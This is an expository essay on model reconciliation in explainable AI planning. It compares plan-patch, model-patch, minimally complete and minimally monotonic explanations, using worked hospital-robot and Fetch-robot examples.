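# Completeness, conciseness, monotonicity and computability as competing requirements for explanations of AI decisions

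## What a plan explanation must do

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Programs that do this, called planners, direct robots and advise people who are making their own plans. Planners sometimes choose actions that the people working with them did not expect, and explainable planning studies how to tell those people why.

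In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed that an explanation should correct the listener's mistakes about the planner's task until the plan looks to her like the best one available. They call this model reconciliation. They also set four requirements for such an explanation: it should leave the listener with no alternative that looks better (completeness), be short (conciseness), still hold whatever true facts she learns later (monotonicity), and be feasible for the planner to find (computability). They note that these requirements often conflict, since an explanation that is very easy to compute may be very hard to understand.

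### Planning models and optimal plans

A planner works from a planning model, which is a formal description of its task. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write it as a tuple of five parts:

M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩

F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at the entrance". A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), the facts that must hold before it can run. Its effects are adds(a), the facts it makes true, and dels(a), the facts it makes false. I is the initial state. G is the goal, a set of facts that must hold at the end, whatever else is true. C gives each action a positive cost.

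An action a can run in a state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it changes s to (s − dels(a)) ∪ adds(a). A plan π is a sequence of actions that leads from I to G, and its cost C(π, M) is the sum of its actions' costs. If, in another model, a precondition fails or the same sequence doesn't reach the goal, its cost in that model is infinite. The plan is optimal in M when C(π, M) = opt(M), where opt(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

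A small invented case will help with the definitions below. A robot stands at the entrance of a damaged hospital and has to reach a ward. Three actions could take it there:

- The north corridor costs 4, and the corridor must be clear.
- The cellar costs 5, and here the cellar door must be unlocked and the passage behind it clear.
- The courtyard costs 6 and has no precondition except that the robot is at the entrance.

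According to the robot's model, the north corridor has collapsed, the cellar door is unlocked, and rubble fills the cellar passage. That leaves the courtyard. The optimal cost is 6, and the robot sets off across the courtyard.

### The same plan in a different model

The robot's commander is outside with an old floor plan. She believes that the north corridor is clear, the cellar door is locked and the passage behind it is clear. As far as she can tell, the robot could have reached the ward at a cost of 4 but chose a plan with a cost of 6. She reasons correctly, but her model differs from the robot's, and in her model the plan is wasteful.

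A plan can also look impossible. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a search-and-reconnaissance robot that starts with the same blueprint as its commander. As it explores, it finds that collapsed walls have opened some paths and rubble has closed others. Its best route now follows a path still blocked on the commander's map, and the route she expects no longer exists.

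In much earlier work, the planner explained its choice in terms of its own model alone, which Chakraborti and colleagues call a soliloquy. This may help a developer who is debugging the planner and knows the model well, but it does little for the commander. The robot could report that it is at the entrance, that the courtyard leads to the ward and that the crossing costs 6, but she already believes all of that. She hasn't heard the news about the north corridor, and an account of how the plan works would not include it because the north corridor plays no part in the plan.

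The planner could instead replace its optimal plan with one that the listener expects, an approach known as explicable planning. This sacrifices some plan quality, and sometimes the expected plan is impossible to carry out, as when the commander's preferred route runs through a collapsed corridor. Model reconciliation keeps the optimal plan and changes the commander's model.

### An explanation as a set of edits

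Let R be the planner's model and H the mental model, which is the planner's best estimate of the planning model the listener attributes to it. H captures what the listener expects the robot to do and to be capable of, not what she could do herself. It is also a modelling device, and Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) concede that nobody carries a formal planning language in her head.

To compare R with H, one breaks each model down into elementary statements: the initial state contains fact f, the goal contains f, action a has precondition f, a adds f, a deletes f, a costs c. The literature writes Γ(M) for the set of statements that make up a model M. A model difference is an item on which the two sets disagree, and the set of all of them is

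D = Γ(R) Δ Γ(H),

where Δ, the symmetric difference, picks out whatever belongs to exactly one of two sets. In the hospital D has three members. "The north corridor is clear" and "the cellar passage is clear" appear only in H, and "the cellar door is unlocked" appears only in R.

An edit corrects one model difference by either adding to H a statement that R contains or removing from H a statement that R lacks. An explanation E is a set of edits, and H+E is the mental model after the listener accepts them.

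Every edit must agree with R, the planner's model. Without this rule, as the 2021 article points out, a planner could produce explanations that are false by its own model. But the model may itself be wrong about the world, so an edit that agrees with it can still be false. If the robot's sensors register a shadow as rubble, its explanation will mention rubble that isn't there.

How much must a set of edits achieve before it counts as an explanation? On the 2017 definition it need only narrow the gap between the cost of the plan and the best cost available:

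C(π, H+E) − opt(H+E) < C(π, H) − opt(H)

The commander starts with a gap of 6 − 4 = 2. Suppose the robot tells her that the north corridor has collapsed and that the cellar door is unlocked. She now sees a route through the cellar at a cost of 5, so the gap shrinks to 1 and the two edits qualify as an explanation. They do not qualify under the 2021 definition, which requires an explanation to make the plan optimal in the edited model. However, the later article also uses the term for sets of edits that do not make the plan optimal. This looser usage is more convenient because it lets us take any set of edits and ask which of the requirements it meets.

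### What the framework takes for granted

The basic framework assumes that the planner has H in full, in the same formal language as R. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real planner would have to learn H, and that what it learned might differ from R in form and level of detail, but they set this problem aside to concentrate on generating explanations. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects the assumption as unrealistic for robots that assist people, because a user would find it cumbersome to spell out her entire mental model. Later versions of the framework work with a range of possible mental models instead.

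Another assumption of the framework is that the listener can plan as well as the planner and so can find the optimal plan in any model she holds. That π is optimal in the edited model H+E is a mathematical fact, from which we can learn something about the listener only if she can see it. She will see it at once if there are three routes to the ward, but if there are thousands, she may accept every edit and still suspect that a better route exists. Weaker planning can also make an edit unnecessary, since a commander who would never have thought of the cellar does not need an edit to rule it out.

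The 2021 article suggests relaxing the condition so that the plan's cost need only be within a margin δ of the optimum. This accommodates a listener who plans slightly less well than the planner, but does not specify how large δ should be for a given person. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be perfectly rational decision-makers, and think accurate models of people's limited reasoning are a long way off.

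The notation H+E is also a simplification, because it holds only if the listener accepts what she hears. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that she might dispute an edit and persuade the planner to revise R, but the definitions of the four requirements do not cover such exchanges.

### The four requirements

*Completeness.* An explanation E of a plan π is complete when

C(π, H+E) = opt(H+E).

An explanation is complete if, once the listener has accepted its edits, she can think of no better plan than the one being explained. The single edit "the north corridor has collapsed" is complete. It rules out the corridor, and the commander still believes that the cellar door is locked, so the courtyard at 6 is the best route left. An edit about the rubble in the cellar would not be complete by itself, because the commander would still think the corridor at 4 was open.

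The definition makes optimal plans the standard. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) treats model reconciliation as a recurring theme in the field but questions whether explanations need optimal plans. For hybrid systems, which mix discrete switches with continuous change, optimal planning is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case. A planner for such a system could not always check whether its explanation was complete.

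*Conciseness.* The measure is the number of edits,

|E| = |Γ(H) Δ Γ(H+E)|,

and the fewer there are, the less the listener has to absorb. The 2017 paper gives the reason without the formula. The 2021 article supplies the count and offers it only as a "useful proxy or first approximation" for how complex an explanation is. The caution seems right. The count treats an edit that upsets everything the commander thought about the building as equal to one about a single door. A designer can attach different weights to different edits, and the search for explanations then runs as before, but the weights have to come from somewhere.

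*Monotonicity.* An explanation E is monotonic when

C(π, H+E′) = opt(H+E′) for every E′ such that E ⊆ E′ ⊆ D.

That is, the plan stays optimal whichever of the remaining model differences the listener corrects later. Since E′ may be E itself, every monotonic explanation is also complete. A complete explanation need not be monotonic, as the hospital example shows. The commander is satisfied after hearing about the north corridor, but then she learns that the cellar door is in fact unlocked. She still believes that the passage behind it is clear, so she now thinks there is a route at 5, and the courtyard looks wasteful again. If the robot had also mentioned the rubble in the passage, learning about the door would not have changed her view of the plan.

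True information can undo a good explanation, even when it brings her model closer to the robot's. Her two mistakes about the cellar had been cancelling each other out, so correcting one exposed the other. Monotonicity protects only against this effect of differences between H and R that exist at the time of the explanation. It offers no guarantee if the building shifts or R turns out to be mistaken.

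The 2021 article gives doctors as an example of people who need monotonicity. They tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and they often have to make sure that what they say later in the treatment doesn't conflict with what they said earlier. Teaching can work without monotonicity, as when students learn Newtonian physics at school and then relativity, which contradicts parts of it, at college.

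*Computability* is the ease with which the planner can find the explanation. The 2017 and 2021 papers give no formula for it, but in practice it depends on how much the planner has to search. To list everything in D, the planner only has to compare two sets of statements. To find the smallest complete explanation, it may have to try one subset of D after another and check each time whether π is optimal in the edited model, which is itself a planning problem. Three model differences have 8 subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

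Computability, which is easily confused with conciseness, concerns the planner's effort in producing an explanation rather than the listener's effort in understanding it. Reciting all of D takes the robot the least work but gives the commander the most to take in. The single edit about the north corridor is the easiest for her to take in, but the robot has to search for it.

### Where the requirements come from

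Chakraborti and colleagues drew on the psychology of explanation. In *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), a review of that field, Lombrozo holds that explanations fit new information in with what a person already believes. An explanation that edits a person's mental model applies this idea fairly literally.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Three of his main findings are relevant to planning. First, explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened instead of some foil Q. Second, explanations are selected. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and pick one or two causes from a list that may be endless. Third, explanations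 are social. The explainer fits them to what he believes the other person believes.

The 2021 article claims that model reconciliation was, as far as its authors knew, the only existing method of plan explanation with all three features. It calls the method social because the method reasons about H, contrastive because completeness compares the plan with its alternatives, and selective because the method looks for small sets of edits. The first description is hard to dispute, but the other two fit less well.

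An ordinary why-question has one or a few foils, but completeness requires ruling out every lower-cost plan. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's observation that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a demand for the full cause, because one needs to understand only the difference between two cases. A planner that must rule out every foil loses much of that advantage. If the commander had asked only "why not the cellar?", the planner could have answered by pointing to the rubble in the passage, without mentioning the north corridor.

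Miller stresses that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. A count of edits doesn't account for these biases. If two complete explanations are equally short, the formulas provide no basis for preferring one, even if a listener would find it much more natural.

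## Five kinds of explanation for one robot plan

The Fetch is a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch, by lowering its torso, before it moves. Otherwise it may topple over. A person operating the robot might not guess this. Chakraborti and colleagues used this as their introductory example in 2017, and Sreedharan and colleagues repeat it in the 2021 article, next to a photograph of a Fetch whose head fractured in an accident. The example has only three model differences, so one can check by hand every explanation the robot could give.

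### The robot's model and the operator's

The robot stands next to a block and has to bring it to another location. Three of its actions matter here:

- *Move* takes the robot from one location to another. It needs a tucked arm and a crouched robot.
- *Tuck* folds in the arm. It also makes the robot crouch, so that the arm can rest on the base.
- *Crouch* lowers the torso and does nothing else.

Tuck and crouch have no preconditions. The published description doesn't specify action costs or the details of picking up and putting down. The simplest way to fill these gaps is to assume that every action costs 1, and that picking up and putting down are the same in both models, work in any posture and don't change it. The robot's optimal plan is then to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down, at a cost of 4.

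The operator believes that the robot can move in any posture and that tucking leaves the torso where it is. In her model, the robot could pick up the block, move and put it down in three actions, so tucking looks like a wasted step. Sreedharan and colleagues note that this problem is common when companies give software to end users. Generic models of the average user lack details that only experts know.

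She is missing three facts:

- (a) Moving needs a tucked arm.
- (b) Moving needs a crouched robot.
- (c) Tucking also makes the robot crouch.

This count treats moving as one type of action, wherever the robot starts and ends. The published edits look more specific. One concerns the move from the second location back to the first, which isn't in the plan. If that edit covered only the return trip, the operator would still think the outward trip needed no preparation, and the explanation would fail. So the edits must apply to moving in general. This fits the experiments of Chakraborti and colleagues, which used the "lifted" representation, where one description covers every instance of an action.

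A "grounded" representation lists each instance separately. With two locations there are two moves, each with two missing preconditions, so the operator would be missing five facts instead of three. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) presents a method that searches for explanations in a grounded representation. The advantage is that an explanation can give the reason an action was possible at a particular step. The drawback is that the explanation's length depends partly on how finely the designer has divided up the actions.

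### The eight possible explanations

The table lists every set of edits the robot could give the operator, including the empty set. "Valid" means the robot's plan reaches the goal in her edited model. A set is complete if the plan is also optimal in that model.

| Edits | Cheapest plan in the edited model | Cost | Robot's plan valid? | Robot's plan optimal? | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
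| none | pick up, move, put down | 3 | yes | no | no |
| {a} | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| {b} | pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | no | no | no |
| {c} | pick up, move, put down | 3 | yes | no | no |
| {a, b} | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | no | no | no |
| {a, c} | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| {b, c} | pick up, tuck *or* crouch, move, put down | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
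| {a, b, c} | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | yes | yes | yes |

The complete subsets are {a}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Each contains (a) or (b), because without a precondition for moving the operator has no reason to expect any preparation. None contains (b) without (c). If she knows that moving needs a crouch but not that tucking provides one, the robot's plan looks impossible to her, since nothing in it seems to lower the torso. Telling her only (b), although it is true, is therefore worse than telling her nothing, which would leave the plan looking merely wasteful.

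### Telling her everything, or everything about the plan

The easiest way to get a complete explanation is to list every model difference, which is the whole set D, here {a, b, c}. This is called a model patch explanation (MPE). It turns the mental model into a copy of the planner's model, in which the plan is assumed to be optimal. An MPE is also monotonic, since the listener has no model differences left to discover, but it is long.

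A plan patch explanation, or PPE, lists only the model differences that concern actions in the plan. If Γ_π(M) is the set of statements in M about the costs, preconditions and effects of those actions, then

E_PPE = Γ_π(R) Δ Γ_π(H).

The Fetch's plan contains both tucking and moving, and each of the three facts is about one or the other, so the PPE is also {a, b, c}.

In other cases the PPE leaves out too much. Suppose the operator also believed that the robot could throw the block to the second location. She would expect it to pick up the block and throw it, at a cost of 2. The robot can't throw. When one model lacks an action, Sreedharan and colleagues give that model a dummy version with a precondition that nothing can satisfy, so the missing throw becomes a fourth model difference. The MPE would include it, but the PPE would not, because the robot's plan involves no throwing. After hearing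 everything about tucking and moving, the operator would still wonder why the robot didn't throw the block.

Chakraborti and colleagues say in the report on their 2018 user study that a PPE ensures that the plan can be carried out, but not that it is optimal. By the formula, this is true only if the two models already agree on the initial state and the goal, because a PPE corrects only actions. In the hospital example from the previous section, the models differ only in the initial state, so the PPE is empty. The study also used maps on which the models differed only in the initial state, yet the researchers classified some explanations as PPEs, so they must have used the term more broadly than the formula defines it.

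Sreedharan and colleagues also consider adapting VAL, a program that checks a plan by simulating its execution. An extended version could run the plan in both models and compare the results. They expect this to produce a kind of PPE, with the same limitations.

### The shortest explanations

A minimally complete explanation, or MCE, is a complete explanation with the fewest edits:

E_MCE = arg min |E| over all complete E ⊆ D

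For the Fetch robot, the explanation is the single edit {a}. The robot tells the operator that it can't move without tucking its arm, so she sees why it does so and can't think of a better plan. No other single edit achieves this.

The MCE fails if she later learns (b). She would then believe that moving needs both a tucked arm and a crouch, and that tucking provides only the first. She would expect the robot to tuck and then crouch, at a total cost of 5, and the plan it carried out would look impossible to her.

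She might learn (b) from the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that when a planner explains several plans in turn, the MCE for a later plan can invalidate the MCE for an earlier one. Suppose the Fetch next has to move with its arm already tucked but its torso raised. It plans to crouch and then move, but the operator knows only (a) and expects it to move at once. The MCE for the new plan is (b), and once she accepts it, she no longer understands the earlier plan.

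A minimally monotonic explanation, or MME, avoids this. It is a monotonic explanation with the fewest edits:

E_MME = arg min |E| over all monotonic E ⊆ D

No single edit in the table is a monotonic explanation, and only two pairs of edits are, {a, c} and {b, c}. Both pairs are MMEs, and both contain (c), the fact that makes (b) harmless.

An MCE is never longer than an MME, because every monotonic explanation is complete and the MCE is the shortest complete one. An MME is never longer than the MPE, because the MPE is also monotonic. For the Fetch robot, the MCE has one edit, the MME has two and the MPE has three. The PPE has no fixed place in this order. It is longer than the MCE for the Fetch but shorter in the hospital example, where it has no edits.

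### An approximation to the MCE

The approximate MCE spares the planner the repeated checks for optimality and puts three simpler conditions in their place:

1. The plan reaches the goal in the edited model.
2. The plan costs less in the edited model than it did in H, or the plan that the listener originally expected no longer works.
3. Every action in the plan contributes to it. That is, it has an effect that a later action or the goal needs, and no action in between undoes that effect.

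The third condition comes from the fact that an optimal plan can't contain an action that contributes nothing. Deleting such an action would leave a lower-cost plan that still worked. The converse doesn't hold, because every action in a plan may be useful even though a different plan has a lower cost.

The approximation makes no mistakes for the Fetch. With no edits or with {c} alone, the operator's expected plan still works and tucking contributes nothing. With {b} or {a, b}, the robot's plan doesn't reach the goal. The other four subsets pass, and they are exactly the complete explanations, so the approximate MCE is {a}.

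The hospital example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the commander already knew that the cellar door was unlocked. She would still expect the robot to take the north corridor, but her second choice would be the cellar, at a cost of 5. The robot tells her that the corridor has collapsed. Her expected plan no longer works, the courtyard route is valid, and its one action reaches the goal. All three conditions hold, so the search stops. But she still thinks the cellar route has a lower cost than the courtyard route, which the search misses because the second condition covers only the plan she first expected.

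### How the five types score

In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues score the types on the four requirements as follows:

| Type | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (or adapted VAL) | no | yes | no | yes |
| MPE | yes | no | yes | yes |
| MCE | yes | yes | no | ? |
| MME | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Approximate MCE | no | yes | no | yes |

For completeness and monotonicity, "no" means that explanations of that type aren't guaranteed to have the property, though some do. The Fetch's PPE is both complete and monotonic, and its approximate MCE is complete.

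The conciseness column is harder to defend. The PPE gets a "yes" and the MPE a "no", although for the Fetch they are the same three edits. Chakraborti and colleagues had already found in their 2017 tests that PPEs often covered the entire model difference, so this overlap is not limited to a toy example. The "yes" for MCEs and MMEs is safer because they are by definition as short as their other guarantees allow, but even the shortest allowed explanation may not be short. When the commander knows about the cellar door, the only remaining model differences are the collapsed corridor and the rubble in the cellar passage. The robot has to mention both, so the MCE, the MME and the MPE are identical.

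The MME is the only type without a "no", so it would be the obvious choice if it were always practical to find. Both minimal types have question marks because finding them may require searching through every combination of model differences.

### Two MMEs, and the one in the literature

The 2017 paper, the 2021 article and the book all present {b, c} as the MME. In the book, Sreedharan and colleagues add a diagram to show that the MCE is shorter than the MME and isn't a subset of it. The table of eight subsets shows that {a, c} is also an MME. It is just as short and contains the MCE, but none of the three works mentions it. This matters in practice because a robot that had already told the operator (a) could reach {a, c} by adding one fact. To reach {b, c} it would have to add two, and it would then have told her all three facts.

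According to the paper, MCEs and MMEs need not be unique, because several model differences can support the same link between two actions in the plan, and the planner need reveal only one of them. In the Fetch example, tucking prepares the robot for moving both by folding the arm and by lowering the torso. With {a, c}, the operator sees folding the arm as the reason for tucking, and with {b, c} she sees lowering the torso as the reason.

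Their general claim, that an MCE may not be part of an MME, is also correct, and a small change to the hospital example shows this more clearly. Suppose the north corridor and the cellar both lead to the ward through the same stairwell. The commander thinks the corridor and the stairwell are clear and the cellar door is locked. In fact, the corridor has collapsed, rubble blocks the stairwell, and the door is unlocked. There are two MCEs, "the corridor has collapsed" and "rubble blocks the stairwell", since either one makes the courtyard her best option. If she hears only about the corridor and then learns the door is unlocked, the cellar looks better than the courtyard. If she hears about the stairwell, nothing else she learns can make either route look passable. The edit about the stairwell is therefore the only MME, and the other MCE is not part of it. A planner that picked one of the two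 MCEs at random would miss the monotonic explanation half the time, even though both are the same length.

The published MME has another consequence that the three accounts don't mention. After {b, c}, the operator knows that moving requires a crouch and that tucking provides one, but the crouch action also provides one at the same cost. As far as she can tell, the robot could pick up the block, crouch, move and put the block down with its arm outstretched throughout. The explanation is still complete because completeness requires only that no other plan have a lower cost, and this plan ties. She can still believe that the arm doesn't need tucking, which is part of the mistake the example warned about.

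After being told {a} or {a, c}, she would always have the robot tuck before moving. Since tucking also lowers the torso, any plan she made from these actions would work on the real robot. In that respect, the one-edit MCE, which isn't monotonic, prepares her better for operating the Fetch than the two-edit MME in the literature.

The two later publications treat ties differently when the listener names a foil, such as "why not just crouch?" In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues require the plan to cost strictly less than the foil, so {b, c} would not be an adequate answer and the robot would have to mention (a). In the book, Sreedharan and colleagues require only that the plan cost no more than the foil, so {b, c} is adequate. Requiring the plan to cost strictly less than every alternative would be too strict, however. If picking up works in any posture, the robot could tuck first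 and pick up the block afterwards. That plan is also valid and also costs 4, so under such a rule even the full list of differences would not explain the original plan.

Evidence about what people prefer doesn't settle the choice between the two MMEs. In a brief report, *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give equal importance to the kinds of model differences that the framework treats as equivalent. Participants preferred explanations about the effects of actions, but {a, c} and {b, c} each contain one effect, (c), and one precondition of moving. The reason to choose {a, c} is that the operator will know to tuck the arm, which neither the number nor the type of edits reflects.

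## Completeness: ruling out better alternatives

A listener who asks "why this plan?" names no alternative, so the planner doesn't know which one she has in mind. In the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues treat her question as covering every possible foil, and the equation for completeness expresses this. As long as some plan reaches the goal, C(π, H+E) = opt(H+E) means the same as

C(π, H+E) ≤ C(π′, H+E) for every sequence of actions π′.

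Sequences that fail in the edited model pass this test automatically, since their cost there is infinite.

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* puts the same demand into logic and splits it in two. One check establishes that the plan works. For a plan of n steps, the other has to establish

¬g₀ ∧ ¬g₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬gₙ₋₁,

where gₜ means that the goal holds after t steps. The formula doesn't mention a single alternative, yet it excludes every plan with fewer than n steps. It counts steps rather than costs, so it amounts to completeness only if all actions cost the same.

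### A plan that works can still look wasteful

A robot may choose a route that costs less than any the listener believes possible, so she thinks it can't work. According to Proposition 1 of the 2021 article, showing her that it works is necessary but not sufficient, even though the route already costs less than every alternative she had in mind.

In the version of the hospital where the north corridor and the cellar share a stairwell, the commander this time believes that rubble blocks the stairwell and that everything else is open. She therefore expects the robot to cross the courtyard at a cost of 6. But the stairwell is clear and the corridor has collapsed, so the robot goes through the cellar at a cost of 5. If it tells her only that the stairwell is clear, she will agree that the cellar route works, but her model will now also include an open north corridor at a cost of 4, which makes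 the cellar route look like the wrong choice. The explanation is complete only if the robot also mentions the collapse. In general, edits that show a plan works are enough only if they don't also make a lower-cost plan work in the person's model.

As printed, the proposition covers cases in which C(π, H) is lower than the cost of the cheapest plan in H. The article's definitions rule out such cases, because they assign an infinite cost to any plan that fails in H. Sreedharan and colleagues presumably mean C(π, H) to be the sum of the costs of π's actions, whether or not π works in H.

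A PPE has a related weakness, as the throwing example showed. Even after the explanation, a plan that uses actions outside π can still look better than π. Sreedharan and colleagues mention in their book that the user studies used a modified PPE, which also takes into account one plan that is optimal in the mental model. For the operator who expected the Fetch to throw the block, it would add that the robot can't throw, and the explanation would be complete. If she also believed in a second shortcut, she would then expect the robot to take that one.

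### Answering only the foil she names

The listener may have a particular alternative in mind and say so. For a named foil π̂, the 2021 article requires only that π reach the goal in the edited model and that

C(π, H+E) < C(π̂, H+E).

The book extends this to a set of foils, which the listener can list or describe, as in "any route through the cellar". The planner then looks for the smallest set of edits after which π costs no more than any of them. A complete explanation passes this test for every set of foils, so the answer is never longer than an MCE and may be much shorter.

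This suits the way people ask for explanations. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) points out that we usually include the foil in the request, unless the context makes it obvious. If the commander has only considered the north corridor, hearing about the collapse will satisfy her, and explaining the cellar as well would waste her time.

Giving the shortest answer to each of her questions can take more edits in total than ruling out every foil at once. Suppose again that the corridor and cellar routes share the stairwell, but this time she believes everything is open, while in fact the corridor has collapsed and rubble blocks the stairwell. When she asks why the robot didn't take the corridor, it has two equally short answers and happens to choose the collapse. When she then asks about the cellar, it has to tell her about the stairwell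 too. An MCE would have mentioned only the stairwell, because that blockage rules out both routes.

The questions must eventually end, because each time a new foil looks better than the plan, the robot has to correct at least one more model difference, and D is finite. In the worst case, the commander receives the whole MPE in instalments. This guarantee depends on the robot having the right H and on the commander being willing to keep asking.

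Many questions only partly describe a foil. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) deals with questions such as why an action is in the plan. It adds the question to the planning model as a constraint, and the planner solves the restricted task. The user can then compare the new plan with the original. If the commander asked why the robot has to use the courtyard, the constraint would forbid the courtyard, and the planner would find that no route remains. The method assumes the user already knows the planner's model, so it makes no edits to H.

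When the planner finds an alternative, it gives the user one example. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues caution that this example doesn't necessarily explain why every plan of the kind she asked about is worse. It does show that they are all worse if it is the best plan that satisfies the constraint, but to find that plan, the planner must solve another optimal planning problem.

### The K best foils, or a margin

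If the listener names no foil, the planner can guess at a few. The 2021 article suggests in a footnote that the top K plans could serve as hypotheses about what she expects, but doesn't develop the idea. This relaxes completeness only if the foils are the K lowest-cost plans in H, before any edits. If they come from the edited model, K makes no difference, because a plan that costs no more than the lowest-cost plan costs no more than any other.

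That should suffice for a listener who has already thought of her alternatives and won't look for new ones. It fails in the case behind Proposition 1, where the commander thought the stairwell was blocked, so every plan in H crossed the courtyard. Once she hears that the stairwell is clear, the cellar route at 5 beats them all, however large K is. The north corridor wasn't among the foils because it became an option only through the explanation, so she can still ask "then why not the corridor?"

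Fixing K in advance causes two other problems. If five plans look better than the robot's and K is three, the explanation doesn't address two of them. Some of the three may also be the same plan with its steps in a different order. Top-quality planning avoids both problems. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) explains that this approach looks for all plans up to a given cost instead of a given number of plans. One version also lets the designer declare certain plans equivalent, so that only one from each group is needed. If π works in H, setting the limit at C(π, H) yields every plan that initially looks at least as good as π. It still leaves out plans that the edits make possible.

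The margin δ relaxes the test differently. The planner can stop before the plan is optimal in the edited model, once

C(π, H+E) − opt(H+E) < δ.

The commander in the earlier example knows about the cellar door but not about the rubble behind it. Once she hears about the corridor, the courtyard looks one unit worse than the cellar. With a margin of δ = 2, the robot can stop explaining at that point. This is reasonable if a difference of one unit doesn't matter to her, but if she asks "isn't the cellar a bit shorter?", the robot has to provide the edit it omitted and tell her about the rubble.

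The margin may not suit a listener who plans slightly less well than the planner. People tend to overlook plans that are hard to find, and such a plan might save a great deal. With a margin, the robot doesn't have to discuss the cellar route, which saves little but is easy to find, so she is likely to think of it. The robot would still have to rule out an elaborate plan with a large saving, even though she would never think of it. Restricting the set of foils to simple plans might better match what she would consider.

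### Listeners who don't plan optimally

According to *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), an agent's decision may puzzle someone either because she misunderstands the task or because she cannot work out the consequences of the actions. A survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), also traces the need for explanations to both model differences and inferential limits. Completeness deals only with misunderstandings of the task.

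Completeness can be defended as a safe standard. If no better plan exists in the edited model, then the listener can't find a valid one, however well or badly she plans, though she may not need every edit. But this defence doesn't cover mistakes. A poor planner may think she has found a better plan because she has forgotten a precondition or added up the costs wrongly. No edit will correct this, since her model already contains the facts that refute the plan.

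Going through the plan the listener has in mind would help. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting users raise foils and then tracing how the foil and the actual plan would unfold. They also suggest simplifying the problem, for instance by leaving out detail or explaining how the plan achieves a subgoal. These methods supplement model reconciliation. A planner that uses them must still run the completeness test, or one of its weaker versions, to find out whether the listener is missing a fact or has reasoned incorrectly.

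### When the planner can't check optimality

The thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* questions the need for optimal plans but doesn't argue the point at length. That doubt is justified if the listener only wants to know whether a plan will work, but showing that the plan is possible won't satisfy someone who suspects there is a better one.

The objection from undecidability is harder to answer. For hybrid systems in general, even whether a plan exists is undecidable, so if a planner finds no plan, one may still exist. Plan existence is decidable for some restricted classes. In temporal planning, where actions take time, it is decidable if time is discrete but undecidable if time is continuous.

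The thesis develops a contrastive method in place of completeness. The user asks, for example, why the plan uses one action and not another, or why an action doesn't come earlier. The method modifies the model so that any plan must follow the user's suggestion, plans again and compares the two plans by duration or number of steps. Users can also question whether the plan's duration is optimal. The tool then repeatedly tightens the model and replans, and reports the best alternative its planner can find. This is evidence that the original plan is good, but the strength of that evidence depends on the planner's ability. To show that no plan of the requested kind exists, the thesis uses reachability analysis within a fixed bound, which doesn't rule out plans beyond that bound.

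Model reconciliation doesn't have to aim at optimality either. The 2020 survey states it for any property τ on which the planner and the listener should agree. The thesis uses reconciliation for tasks that have no solution. In a warehouse example, a person expects the robot to follow a certain route, and the explanation is that there is an obstacle in one of the cells. The robot and the person need to agree that a plan fails, not on which plan is best.

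A designer who gives up optimal planning should be careful about keeping the formula for completeness, because the 2017 and 2021 definitions assume that π is optimal in R. Suppose the cellar is open from end to end and crossing it costs 5, but the planner overlooks it and sends the robot across the courtyard at a cost of 6. The commander believes the cellar door is locked and the corridor is clear. If the robot tells her that the corridor has collapsed, the courtyard becomes the best route in her model. The edit is true and satisfies C(π, H+E) = opt(H+E), but she accepts an inferior plan because the robot hasn't corrected her mistake about the door.

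### Why the designer made this plan the best one

A complete explanation rules out better plans within a given task, but it doesn't explain why someone set up the task so that this plan would be the best. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) argues that explaining only the robot's choice may mislead users by drawing their attention away from the designer. In the paper's example, a wide robot has to reach a flag. The designer wants the operator to see advertisements along one route, so he points the robot towards that route and uses boxes to narrow another passage. The explanation "The robot is too wide for the passage" is true and shows that the robot's route is the best available, but it doesn't mention that the designer put the boxes there.

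Their explanation has three parts:

- The first makes π optimal in the mental model, which is ordinary completeness.
- The second adds facts until every optimal plan in the mental model achieves the designer's goal, with π still among them.
- The third is counterfactual. It changes something the designer controlled in the initial state, such as the boxes, so that at least one optimal plan no longer achieves his goal.

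The algorithm looks for the fewest changes across all three parts. The counterfactual may not exist, for example if every plan would have achieved the designer's goal anyway. The method also needs a hypothesis about that goal, and it doesn't explain why the designer has it. Since a designer may prefer to hide his influence, Caglar and colleagues expect the explanation to come from an outside system working for the user.

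The algorithm was tested on 20 problems from five standard planning domains. Average times ranged from about 8 to 76 seconds per problem, compared with less than half a second for an MCE. The part about the robot was as short as the MCE in every case, and the designer's part added one or two changes.

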